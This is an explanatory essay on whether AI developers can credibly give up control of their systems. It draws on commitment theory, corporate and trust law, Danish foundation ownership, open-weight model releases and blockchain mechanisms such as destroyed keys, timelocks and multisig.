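# Whether AI developers can credibly commit to giving up control of the systems they built

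## What giving up control means, and why the promise is hard to believe

Suppose the founder of an AI company hands control of its main system to an independent board of trustees, which decides when a new version may go on sale. Three years later, a competitor is about to overtake the company, the trustees refuse to approve a release, and the founder wants control back.

The case is imaginary, but AI developers have made promises of this general kind. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a separate trust the power to elect some of its directors. Other developers have published their models for anyone to copy. Developers do this partly to reassure people who fear that a few executives will control a very powerful technology. These people may be more willing to work for a company, fund it or leave it unregulated if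 its executives cannot act alone. The reassurance works only if people believe it. Economists and political scientists call a promise a credible commitment if the promiser will still find it best to keep, or will have no choice but to keep, when the temptation to break it arrives.

### Formal and practical control

Formal control is the legal right to make decisions, such as appointing directors or approving a model's release. Practical control is the ability to put decisions into effect, through staff, computing power, money, passwords or the files that contain the model. A founder can sign away formal control and keep nearly all practical control.

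*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how a subordinate can gain control without anyone breaking a rule. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but has a reason to do so only after learning enough about the options to prefer one. Let E be the chance that the superior is informed and e the chance that the subordinate is. If their interests partly overlap, an uninformed superior does better to accept the subordinate's proposal than to choose blindly. The subordinate therefore gets his way with probability (1 − E)e, despite having no formal right to decide. Suppose that trustees inform themselves about one release in five and that managers understand nine in ten. The managers' proposal then prevails in 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of cases, while the trustees keep their full legal powers. Aghion and Tirole found that overload and urgency shift real authority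 towards the subordinate, because they leave the superior too little time to investigate. Splitting formal authority among several superiors has a similar effect.

A developer can hand over several different things:

- Model weights, the trained numbers that make up the system. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it, so a founder who gives the weights away and keeps a copy has given up only exclusive use.
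- Computing power, meaning the data centres or the contracts to rent them. Trustees who own the weights but depend on the founder's machines cannot run or retrain the model on their own.
- Release decisions, which cover whether a model goes on sale, to whom and when.
- The rules for the model's behaviour, which state what it should refuse to do and whose instructions it should follow. The staff who train the model decide how far it follows them.
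- Board seats, and with them the power to hire and dismiss the chief executive.
- The power to amend any of these arrangements.

A founder who gives up every power except the power to amend the rules has given up very little. Even a rule that looks absolute can leave that power in place. *Institutional commitments and democracy* (Sánchez-Cuenca, 1997) cites Article 79 of the German constitution, which places certain other articles beyond amendment but can itself be amended. A determined majority could amend Article 79 and then change the articles it had protected. Lawyers call a rule entrenched when it is harder to change than ordinary rules. To judge how secure an entrenched rule is, we need to know how hard it is to change the provision that entrenches it.

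### The commitment problem

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explained how a person can gain by losing options. He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants the seller to believe he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so achieves little, because the seller knows the buyer would pay more rather than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. Since he will no longer pay more than $16,000, the seller must either accept that price or not sell to him.

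Promises depend on the same power to bind oneself. Textbooks list the right to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. Schelling noted that it is a privilege because nobody would lend to a company that no court could reach. A founder who tells employees and the public that the trustees will have the final say needs somebody who can hold her to it and who is hard to persuade to release her. In the house example, the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, and the third party, who will otherwise collect nothing, has every reason to accept. Trustees with the power to release a founder from her obligations are in much the same position, since she can approach them with an offer too.

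Even a founder who isn't greedy can face this problem. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) assumed a policymaker who shares society's goals and understands the effects of every policy. They showed that such a policymaker can still do worse by choosing the best action at each moment than by following a fixed rule. In their simplest example, society would prefer to have no houses on a flood plain. If people were sure the government would never build dams there, they would settle elsewhere. But they know that once the houses stand, the government will think dams worth the cost, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. Patents pose the same problem. Once an invention exists, society gains by letting everyone copy it, but inventors who expect this will invent less.

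Kydland and Prescott set the problem out over two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the policies in each period, x₁ and x₂ what people do in response, and S the welfare of society. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how people's decisions depend on policy, including the policy that they expect. When the second period comes, the policymaker takes x₁ as settled and chooses π₂ so that

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

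The best plan, worked out at the start, has a further term on the left-hand side:

(∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

This term measures how the policy people expected in period two affected what they did in period one. By period two they have already acted, so the policymaker has no reason to count it. For an AI company, x₁ would include researchers deciding to join, donors deciding to give and officials deciding to hold off on regulating, all expecting that the trustees would be in charge. Once those people have acted, even a well-meaning founder can conclude that everyone would be better off if she overruled a refusal from the trustees.

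Concern for reputation usually restrains such reasoning, since a founder who breaks one promise will find it harder to convince people of the next. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) studied how well that restraint worked on kings. A ruler can commit either by building a record of responsible behaviour or by accepting rules that leave no room for a breach, and they found that the record was very seldom enough. The usual reason was war, because a king whose survival was at stake cared more about the money he could keep by defaulting than about loans he might want in ten years. Kings also repudiated their commitments when a richer source of funds appeared. Edward I of England, for example, confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale. The parallel with a laboratory that starts on donations and later finds investors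 is loose, but the incentive is similar, because the people who were promised something no longer supply the money.

England also offers a case where constraint seems to have worked. In 1604–05 the Crown borrowed £111,891, nominally for one year, and in December 1609 it still owed £20,363. After the revolution of 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's assent to change its agreements, and Parliament represented the owners of wealth, who had their own reasons to refuse. Within nine years government borrowing had grown more than tenfold. This is good evidence that lenders trusted the new arrangement, but because North and Weingast set aside much of the period's economic and religious history, it is weaker evidence about which part of the arrangement lenders trusted.

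The best-known image of self-binding is Homer's Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them and so told his crew to tie him to the mast. The political theorist Jon Elster made the story central to the study of commitment in a 1979 book, and many writers have compared constitutions to ropes with which a society binds itself. Elster later doubted the comparison. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he explained that he had come to take seriously the historian Jens Arup Seip's objection that people in politics "never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster thought the remark too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view, and he pointed out that Ulysses also put wax in his rowers' ears.

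Two laws in Sánchez-Cuenca's article illustrate the difference between restricting others and restricting oneself. A religious government that writes Sunday closing into the constitution restricts shopkeepers and future governments, but still does what it wanted to do anyway. A government that writes in a ban on subsidies to state-owned firms restricts itself, because it expects pressure to pay them. Company charters can contain both kinds of rule. A rule that stops future investors from removing the founder's chosen trustees restricts other people, as the Sunday closing law does. Only a rule that restricts the founder herself, such as one that stops her from releasing a model without the trustees' consent, is evidence that she has given anything up.

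### Removing an option, raising its cost, handing over a veto

A commitment device is an arrangement made now that takes away a later option or attaches a penalty to it. Hernán Cortés left himself and his men no way to retreat when he sank his boats in Mexico. Sánchez-Cuenca gives the example of a man who authorises his boss to cut his wages by 5% for every kilo he gains in a month. The man can still overeat, but gaining weight now costs him money. Publishing a model's weights resembles sinking the boats, since nobody can recall every copy, whereas a contractual penalty or a public pledge resembles the wage cut.

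Giving someone else a veto, by contrast, leaves the option in place but requires that person's consent to use it. The veto is only as reliable as that person's willingness and ability to refuse. If the founder can dismiss the veto holder or withhold information from her, the veto holder will tend to approve whatever the founder would have done alone. A truly independent veto holder, however, may use the power for purposes the founder never intended. Sánchez-Cuenca treats this as a general trade-off in delegation, in which giving the agent more autonomy makes the commitment more credible but also makes the agent more likely to act against the principal.

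He also argues that rules never make a commitment fully credible, because enough people can always decide to ignore or replace them. For example, a 1985 American law aimed to balance the budget by 1991, but Congress could repeal it the same way it had passed it, and did so in 1990. The deficit in 1991 was $265 billion. Whatever makes a rule hard to undo usually also makes it hard to adopt. The exception is a rule that takes a simple majority to pass and a much larger one to change. Founding a company offers an opportunity to make such rules, because the few people who hold all the votes can adopt terms that a larger group of shareholders would later struggle to change.

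### When retaking control pays

A short calculation brings these devices together. Let G be what the founder gains if she retakes control, p the chance that somebody stops her, L the penalty she suffers in that case, and K the cost of trying, which she pays either way. Retaking control does not pay when

(1 − p)G − pL − K < 0,

or, solved for p, when p > (G − K)/(G + L).

If G = 100, L = 50 and K = 5, the chance that somebody stops her must exceed 95/150, or about 63%, to deter her. At 70%, she expects to lose 10 by trying, so she leaves the trustees alone.

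Suppose a crisis raises the gain to 400, perhaps because a rival is close to a decisive lead or the company will fail without a release. If nothing else changes, p must now exceed 395/450, or about 88%. At 70%, the founder now expects to gain 80 instead of losing 10. To deter her at that level, the designers would have needed a penalty above 164 instead of 50, or a cost of trying above 85 instead of 5. An arrangement that worked for years can therefore fail even if its wording and trustees stay the same.

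A real crisis is likely to be worse than this, because it changes the other quantities too. Penalties such as lost reputation or a lawsuit fall in the future, and a founder who fears for the company's survival will discount them, as the kings in North and Weingast's account did. If a penalty of 50 feels like 10, p must exceed 96% to deter the attempt. Urgency also gives trustees less time to inform themselves, which by Aghion and Tirole's reasoning lowers p just when it needs to rise. Removing the option altogether is appealing because it sets p to 1. The left-hand side is then −L − K, and no gain, however large, makes the attempt worthwhile.

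The numbers are illustrative, and the inequality leaves out several possibilities. It treats the founder as one person with a settled aim, although companies contain factions and staff may refuse to help. It also assumes a single dramatic attempt to regain control. Schelling noted that someone facing a threat of punishment can proceed by steps too small to trigger it, and a founder might likewise regain control gradually, one friendly appointment or waiver at a time. Finally, the inequality does not allow for a settlement in which the trustees agree to stand aside.

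The most serious omission is that a founder may honestly change her mind. She may learn that the trustees are incompetent, or that a safety rule written for weak models does harm with strong ones, and society might then be better off if she succeeded in taking back control. G measures only what she gains, so the inequality does not distinguish that case from a plain seizure of power. Outsiders also have trouble telling the two apart. Schelling observed that people who retreat from a commitment look for a reinterpretation under which they have kept it, and a purpose as broad as benefiting humanity allows many reinterpretations, so a sincere founder and an opportunist may give the same justification. An arrangement strict enough to stop the opportunist will sometimes stop the sincere founder too, which is a drawback of making the commitment credible.

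### Companies, foundations and blockchains

Much of the evidence on whether founders keep such promises comes from a few kinds of organisation. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The shareholders normally elect those directors. A foundation has no shareholders, and its board must use its assets, which sometimes include a controlling stake in a company, for the purpose in its founding documents.

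A blockchain is a ledger, most often of payments, that many computers store and update under shared rules, with no central bookkeeper. The participants who approve new entries are called validators, or miners on some networks. They have practical control because a change to the rules has no effect until enough of them run the software that contains it. People who reject a change can create a fork, a copy of the system that continues under different rules or leaders. A fork gives dissenters a way out that the shareholders or employees of an ordinary company lack, although a copy that few people join may be worth little. Blockchains are a useful comparison because their founders often set out to leave nobody in charge, and because some blockchains have since faced emergencies. An emergency can reveal recentralization, the return of decisions to a small group after a formal transfer to a wider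 one.

### Four views

Some people think law can bind founders, because charters, trusts and regulators with the power to sue can raise p and L far enough if the drafters close loopholes in the amendment rules. Others are more sceptical and think only an irrevocable release, such as publishing the weights, is binding, because lawyers can rewrite any legal document. A third group thinks the form of a rule matters less than who enforces it, and that rules hold only when others, such as employees, investors, users or governments, can punish a breach and expect to gain by doing so. A fourth group thinks developers should keep some control, because a system that nobody can correct or withdraw may be more dangerous than one controlled by a fallible company.

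These views disagree about facts that the historical record can at least partly settle. The legal view needs cases in which founders tried and failed to rewrite the rules that bound them, and in which trustees or outside authorities successfully used their powers against management. The case for irrevocable release is weaker if a few insiders can retake even a network designed to have no owner. Those who rely on punishment have to show that the people able to punish a founder remain willing to do so when a crisis has made them want the same thing as the founder. The case for leaving developers some control depends largely on whether founders give up control in ordinary times, when little forces them to, and on whether people who take emergency powers hand them back.

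## The view that law can bind founders

Lawyers who think founders can bind themselves start from property law. If a founder gives away her controlling shares and the gift is final, the courts treat the recipient as the owner, and the founder has no more right to vote those shares than a stranger has. Danish founders often do this near the end of their careers by giving their companies to industrial foundations, nonprofit bodies whose main asset is a controlling stake in a business. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) explain in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* that under Danish law the transfer must be irrevocable. The founder chooses the first board, whose members then usually choose their own successors. Board members receive fixed fees, and nobody can vote them out or remove them through a takeover. Such foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies, and one has controlled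 the brewer Carlsberg since 1882.

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman apply similar reasoning to AI. As outside counsel, they helped design the trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors, so they are defending their own work. They write that Anthropic's founders believed outside laws and norms did not yet limit AI developers the way they limit makers of other powerful technologies. A company that wanted limits therefore had to build them from corporate law. Unlike a public pledge, such limits give somebody other than the founder a right that a court will enforce, even if the founder changes her mind.

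How much protection that right gives depends on the device.

### Nonprofit parents and purpose trusts

A nonprofit parent is a nonprofit that owns enough of a company to control it. The nonprofit's directors must use its assets for a stated purpose and may not pay the profits to themselves. The company's managers have no such duty, and they do what the directors want mainly because the directors can replace them. The directors can usually amend the nonprofit's charter. In the United States, state attorneys general supervise charities and can sue over misuse of charitable assets, but members of the public seldom can.

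Danish law gives outsiders little power over a foundation's directors. Private parties generally cannot sue directors for mismanagement, and the regulator can replace them only for gross violations. Hansmann and Thomsen knew of one recent case in which it had done so, involving a foundation used to evade creditors. A founder with friends on the board can therefore keep much of her influence without breaking any rule. The board can also gradually give up the foundation's control of the company by letting the company sell shares to investors until the foundation no longer has a majority.

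In a purpose trust, trustees hold property, such as voting shares, for a stated purpose. Unlike an ordinary trust, it has no beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees misbehave, so someone else must be able to. Under the Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020), the trust's terms can name an enforcer, and a court can appoint one if nobody named is willing and able to act. The Delaware Code has also allowed the person who creates the trust to sue and to choose others who may. Anthropic and certain groups of its long-standing stockholders can enforce the company's trust, but the public cannot, even though its long-term benefit is part of the trust's purpose.

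The Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts* (2023) allows a trust's purpose to be changed only by a few statutory routes, one of which applies when the purpose has become unlawful. But a founder rarely needs to change a purpose as broad as benefiting humanity. It is easier to influence what the trustees know. Anthropic's trustees may request any information reasonably appropriate to their task, but the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidentiality or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The company's staff will normally be the first to judge whether an exception applies. Trustees cannot contest the withholding of a document they don't know exists, which leaves them in the position of Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior.

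### Share classes, charters and supermajorities

Trustees need some power over the company, and a special class of shares can give it to them. These shares carry the right to elect certain directors but almost no claim on profits. Other shareholders cannot fill those seats, and the trustees can go to court if the company ignores their vote. The charter determines who can abolish the class. The shares only let the trustees choose directors. Once elected, directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, so the trustees cannot order them to block a release. Managers can also weaken the trustees' position by adding seats to the board or moving valuable work into another company, unless the charter forbids it.

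A special share class is evidence that a founder has surrendered control only if whoever holds the shares is independent of the founder. When the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks listed in 2021, it gave employees a class with ten times the votes of common stock, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, which argues for more democratic control of AI companies. But founders more often keep the extra votes themselves. Google and Facebook both have share classes with unequal votes, which let a founder sell most of a company and still control it.

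The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors of these companies to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. This requirement does not create a duty to the people who stand to gain or suffer. If the directors' decision is informed and disinterested, it satisfies the law unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In a private company worth $100 billion, 2% would be about $2 billion, but once the company listed, $2 million would be enough. Listing therefore makes this kind of lawsuit far easier to bring, though it may also expose directors to more pressure for profit.

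The duty is so flexible that directors hardly need to evade it, and stockholders can vote to remove the public benefit from the charter. An earlier version of the Delaware statute required a two-thirds vote for certain changes, according to teaching materials from the Association of American Law Schools (AALS, 2021). The current text has no such rule. Investors can also press a company to abandon its plans to become a public benefit corporation, as the Collective Intelligence Project says happened at the online marketplace Etsy.

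A company can put its own supermajority rule in its charter. Suppose that abolishing the trustees' powers takes 80% of the votes. If the founder and her allies hold 30%, they need most of the other shareholders to agree. They can also veto a change that everyone else wants, so a rule meant to protect the trustees can protect the founder too. If they hold 85%, the rule doesn't restrict them. A shareholder can sue if the company counts the votes wrongly or skips the vote. The founder may still avoid the rule by issuing shares to friendly investors or, if the charter doesn't entrench the 80% threshold, by first lowering it with an ordinary majority.

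At Anthropic, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call this a "failsafe", because it protects investors from trustees who misuse their powers. The founders could also use it to free themselves from the trust if they gathered enough votes, although the required majority grows over time.

### Outside vetoes and agreements with regulators

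An outside veto usually takes the form of a golden share, whose holder can block certain actions, such as a sale or a change of purpose, but does not run the company. The Collective Intelligence Project suggests giving one to an organisation committed to the company's values, which could stop specific violations of its mission. The share restricts both directors and shareholders, and the holder can sue if they act without its consent. Nobody can remove the veto without the holder's consent, provided removal is on the list of actions it can block. The veto covers only the actions on that list, so a veto over selling an AI company may not prevent the company from licensing its best model exclusively to another firm. The founder can also offer the holder something in return for consent.

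Regulators are harder to pay off. A company can promise an official in writing to keep certain arrangements, often in return for approval of a transaction or a decision not to sue. OpenAI has made such agreements with state attorneys general. These agreements bind the company, but they bind its founders personally only if the founders sign for themselves. The official can take a breach to court, but outsiders usually cannot, and the official and the company can agree to amend the terms. Officials have investigators and legal powers, and founders do not appoint them. But they may lose interest or lose an election, and a company that dislikes the terms can wait for a more sympathetic successor or test the limits of vague wording.

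### How much several vetoes add

Because each device has gaps, designers often combine them. Suppose a founder can take back control only if three bodies all consent, and each has a 50% chance of consenting. If they decide independently, her chance of success is 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), but if she appointed all three and they always vote alike, it is 50%, the same as with one body.

In the earlier example, the chance of being stopped had to exceed about 63% to deter the founder in ordinary times. Three independent bodies stop her 87.5% of the time, which is enough, but three that vote alike stop her only 50%.

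Most real bodies fall somewhere between. If c is the share of occasions on which all three vote as a bloc, and they decide independently the rest of the time, her chance of success is

0.5c + 0.125(1 − c).

When c is one half, this comes to about 31%. Two independent bodies would let her through only 25% of the time, so adding a third veto holder helps less than making the first two independent.

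A crisis weakens even bodies with no ties to the founder. In the earlier example, the crisis also raised the required chance of being stopped to almost 88%. Three independent bodies provide just less than that even if none changes its mind. But they will probably all hear the same warnings about a competitor or an approaching bankruptcy. If each becomes 80% likely to consent, the founder succeeds 51% of the time.

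A founder can also improve her odds by asking repeatedly. If each request has an independent 12.5% chance of success, asking once a year for five years gives her a 49% chance of succeeding at least once. Drafters can reduce this risk by limiting how often the same proposal can be made.

If the bodies cannot tell good changes from bad ones, their vetoes also block seven in eight of the good ones.

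### Steward ownership

Advocates of steward ownership rely less on vetoes and more on removing the financial motive. *Steward Ownership* (Sanders and Neitzel, 2025) sets out two principles: the people who control a business, its stewards, should be actively involved in it, and its profits should serve the business or its purpose. Stewards can vote and draw a market salary, but cannot take profits or the proceeds of winding the company up. Investors may receive a return but get no control. Lawyers call the ban on paying profits to stewards an asset lock, although the company can still buy, sell and invest its assets.

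An asset lock reduces what the founder gains by retaking control, because she cannot turn control into dividends. For the same reason, it makes her less likely to accept a bribe from a buyer. It does not weaken other motives, such as pride, ambition or the belief that she would make better decisions than anyone else, and those may matter more to the founder of an AI company.

The best-known American case is Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company. In 2022 its founder, Yvon Chouinard, transferred his shares into a structure in which a purpose trust holds the votes and the profits go to fighting climate change. Oregon passed a law for stewardship trusts in 2019 because the existing rules on purpose trusts contained restrictions that did not suit a business (Oregon State Bar, 2025). Under the Oregon law, a separate trust enforcer supervises the trustee and can sue.

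Sanders and Neitzel helped write a German draft law for a company with a built-in asset lock, and Sanders sits on the advisory board of a foundation that promotes the idea. Under the draft, stewards could not sell or bequeath their positions. If they closed the company, its remaining assets would go to another company of the same kind or to a charitable foundation. The German justice and finance ministries (BMJV and BMF) proposed their own version in *Rahmenkonzept für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026), after a coalition agreement promised an "unalterable" asset lock. The German chambers of commerce (DIHK) called the project the wrong priority in their *Stellungnahme* (2026) and said that any lock must be open to reliable auditing and enforcement. A succession expert quoted in VerkehrsRundschau's *Neue Rechtsform für Unternehmen sorgt für Kritik* warned, when the new form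 was still only a plan, that it lacked flexibility.

None of this obliges a founder to leave. The German draft lets stewards serve as managing directors and does not require an independent supervisory board, so the same few people could run the company and supervise themselves. Sanders and Neitzel acknowledge this problem and note that it is common in companies whose owners also manage them. They also think current stewards should choose future ones for their leadership and shared values. A founder could therefore give up her wealth, remain in charge for decades and then help pick her successor. That would be a good outcome for many family businesses, but it would not reassure people who fear that one person will control a powerful AI system.

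### The evidence from Denmark

The largest body of evidence on whether such structures last comes from Denmark. In *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) followed 394 foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with roughly 50,000 other limited companies. The foundation-owned companies averaged 817 employees, against 38 for companies in general, so Thomsen and colleagues also compared them separately with large companies and with family firms.

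They measured stability by how much the largest owner's percentage stake varied over the period. After adjusting for size, profitability and other differences, they found that the standard deviation of that stake was 3.5 percentage points lower in the foundations' companies than in all others, 2.7 points lower than in large companies and 2.6 points lower than in family firms. The foundations' companies also closed or merged into other firms less often (1.5% against 2.8%), but the difference from family firms on this measure was not statistically significant. A family that cares about its company may keep it going about as well as a foundation does, without an irrevocable transfer.

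Thomsen and colleagues estimated that 30% of foundation-owned companies survived beyond 40 years, compared with 10% of others. Much of this gap could come from selection. Founders typically create a foundation about 30 years after starting the company, so a business that fails in its first decade almost never has one. Thomsen and colleagues therefore also compared companies that had already reached age 30. By age 60, 30% of the foundation-owned companies had disappeared, compared with 80% of the others.

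That comparison removes the early failures but does not account for how founders choose which companies to give to foundations. They may give away strong, cautious companies and sell weak ones, and Thomsen and colleagues think this very likely. Hansmann and Thomsen doubt that such selection explains the companies' good profits, because the foundations in their sample of 110 firms had been in control for about four decades on average, long enough for an early advantage to fade. But the sample could not include companies that did badly under a foundation and closed before the study began. The funding of the survival study is another reason for some caution, since Thomsen and colleagues disclosed in a *Corrigendum* (2019) that nine industrial foundations had helped pay for the research project behind it.

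Selection matters less for the narrower claim that a foundation can hold on to a company. Thomsen and colleagues counted mergers as well as bankruptcies as the end of a company, so part of the survival gap reflects foundations' refusal to sell, which is what an irrevocable transfer should produce. Many foundation charters require the foundation to keep a majority stake, and the ownership figures suggest that these requirements usually hold.

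It is harder to tell whether these legal limits would hold against a living founder, because most Danish industrial foundations received their companies from owners who are now long dead and cannot try to take back control. The foundations also rarely have to choose between their company and their purpose. The Hempel Foundation's charter, which Hansmann and Thomsen call typical, requires the foundation first to secure the continuation and development of its companies, and then to support charitable causes from the profits. By contrast, trustees who refused to let an AI company release its main product would be acting against the company's commercial interest. The dispute between Novo Nordisk's controlling foundation and the company's board is one of the few recent tests of how such a foundation behaves in a conflict.

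Hansmann and Thomsen think founders choose foundations partly to keep control "beyond the grave". Managers in the Netherlands have also used foundations to entrench themselves. How well foundation ownership works also seems to depend on the surrounding institutions. *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* reports that these firms perform somewhat worse financially than comparable family firms, and the international review *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023) concludes that success requires "a climate of good governance that cannot be taken for granted".

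Founders can decide board membership in advance. In 39% of the companies Hansmann and Thomsen studied, the foundation's board and the company's board overlapped completely, so the foundation provided little independent check. Companies with no more than two of their directors on the foundation's board earned 6.4% on their assets, compared with 3.8% for the rest. Returns were highest when the company's directors held some of the seats on the foundation's board, but no more than a quarter. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that one or two shared members keep the foundation informed without letting the company's directors dominate it.

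Hansmann and Thomsen's evidence comes mostly from comparing different companies, and the effect of their broader governance index disappeared when they looked only at changes within each company. Danish lawmakers nevertheless acted on the preliminary findings. Until 2011, most members of a savings bank foundation's board also had to sit on the bank's board. The legislature abolished this requirement after a series of bank failures.

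## The view that only an irrevocable release binds

Advocates of open-source software and blockchains tend to distrust charters and trustees, which always leave someone able to release a founder from her promise. They would believe the promise if she no longer had the means to break it, or if the people who relied on it could leave with a working copy of the system.

### Neutral rules and the freedom to leave

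Vitalik Buterin (2020), who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, thought people accept some powerful systems and resent others largely because of "credible neutrality", meaning that anyone who looks at a system's design can easily see that it neither favours nor penalises particular people. Paying a fixed reward to whoever adds the next block of entries to a ledger is credibly neutral, but paying Bob 1,000 coins because he has written a lot of code is not, even if he deserves the money. Buterin advised designers to keep particular people and outcomes out of the rules, to let anyone check how the rules operate, and to keep them simple. He also advised changing them rarely, because a designer who can rewrite a rule at any time can adjust it to suit her friends, but cannot know whom a rule will benefit in the distant future.

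By this standard, "anyone may download this model" is a more believable offer than "companies we approve may use it". Buterin did not insist on perfect neutrality, though, because no neutral rule exists for providing some useful things. In those cases, he suggested putting the imperfect rule in a part of the system that users can abandon together. He argued that designers should make it easier for people to leave if they may lose their say in decisions.

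Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. Its members can complain, which Hirschman called voice, or leave, which he called exit. Customers who leave a hosted AI service normally have to start again with a different product, but those with a copy of the weights can leave the company and keep the product. Hirschman also observed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, which deprives those who stay of their most effective critics. With a large AI model, the first to leave would probably be companies with their own data centres, and the individuals left behind would have less influence.

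The Ethereum Foundation (2026), the nonprofit that first developed Ethereum, has set itself a "walkaway test". Ethereum will pass if it can keep working and evolving without the Foundation and today's core developers. The Foundation also requires the projects it supports to pledge never to change their open-source licences, so that users always have a predictable way out. It admits that several attempts to create alternative stewards for Ethereum have died out.

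### What publishing the weights gives up

Suppose a developer posts a model's weights on a public website. Within days, thousands of people have downloaded them, and some have retrained the model and posted their own versions. If the developer then deletes the original, the copies still work. She can no longer stop people from using the released version, see how they use it or make them install an update. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes modified versions appearing within days of a release. For example, after Meta published a small model called Muse Glimmer in August 2026, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face posted a derivative, *Optime 30B* (arpecious, 2026), with Glimmer's documentation still attached.

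In the earlier calculation, p is the chance that somebody stops the founder. Publishing the weights sets p to 1, but only for attempts to take that version away from people who already have it. This permanence also worries people who fear that a published model could turn out to be dangerous.

The developer still decides whether to publish the next model. This may be the most valuable power she keeps, because a copy becomes less useful as newer models overtake it. She also keeps the training data, and others can modify the model but cannot reproduce it without that data. She still owns the brand, so a modified version has to win users under another name.

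She also keeps the hosted service, which matters because few people will run a large model themselves. In October 2026 Meta published Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, or weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) explains that the model runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 816 of the combined 1,024 gigabytes. Most people will still find it easier to use a website, whose owner decides which version they get and what it costs.

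Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, points out that a vendor still controls an AI agent on a user's own machine if the vendor writes the agent's permissions and can revise them. She also notes that users cannot transfer their history with one company's system to another's. A person who has a copy of the weights but not that history has only part of what she was using.

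### Licences that limit the release

A company can use a licence to keep some control over a model after publishing its weights. The weights of Muse Spark Open are free to download, and developers pay nothing to adapt the model or put it in their own software. But according to *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026), a company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. The licence also prohibits military and critical infrastructure uses and requires products to display the model's name.

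The $20 million rule names no company, but in practice it applies to those best able to compete with Meta's own service. Meta's earlier licence for Llama 2 worked similarly, requiring any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. In 2023 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, objected that such limits on use kept Llama 2 from qualifying, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason'*.

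Some model licences are expressly revocable, while the Chinese OpenAtom Model License (*开放原子模型许可证 第一版*) grants perpetual rights that contributors can revoke only in listed circumstances. Revoking a licence doesn't erase existing copies, and an anonymous hobbyist may ignore the revocation, but a cloud company with customers and assets can't, because the developer can sue it. A revocable licence therefore most constrains the users who could build a serious alternative.

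### Destroyed keys, delays and shared keys

Blockchain developers have more ways to give up control, because they can write the limits into the program itself. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain. Its developers often keep an administrator key, a secret number that authorises changes to the program. They can destroy the key, but outsiders cannot verify that no copy survives. A safer method is to remove the administrator's role from the program, or never to include one, because anyone can then read the code and see that no key would work.

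The developers of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments, gave up their power to change its core contracts in 2020. A Dutch court later sentenced one of them, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering, but the contracts kept running. Hu and Rong call this an "incapacitation gap", in which the authorities can identify the person responsible but that person cannot alter the system. They consider it a serious problem for governments, but it is also the strongest evidence available that a founder has given up control.

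Unchangeable code can still depend on things that people control. Most users reached Tornado Cash through a website. When the US Treasury imposed sanctions in 2022, the site went offline and use of the service fell sharply. Some contracts pass their work to a second contract, and an administrator can change which contract that is. A reader who checks only the first contract would wrongly conclude that nobody can change the system.

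Developers who want to be able to repair mistakes can keep the key but accept a delay. They publish each proposed change, and the program blocks it for a fixed time. Users who dislike the change can withdraw their money first. The delay protects them only if it gives them enough time to notice the proposal and then leave. Suppose the delay is seven days, users take two days to notice, and the system can pay out at most 10% of its deposits per day. If everyone wants to leave, only half of the money can be withdrawn in time. A delay also postpones urgent repairs, so designers often let a small group bypass it, which restores much of the power that the delay removed.

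Another method is to split control among n key holders and require signatures from at least k of them for any change. Any k holders can then make a change, and any n − k + 1 can block one by refusing to sign or by losing their keys. With five holders and a threshold of three, any three can take control or cause a deadlock. Raising the threshold to four makes a takeover harder, but two lost keys can then freeze the system permanently. The arrangement also depends on whether the founder chose the holders, as with the vetoes discussed earlier.

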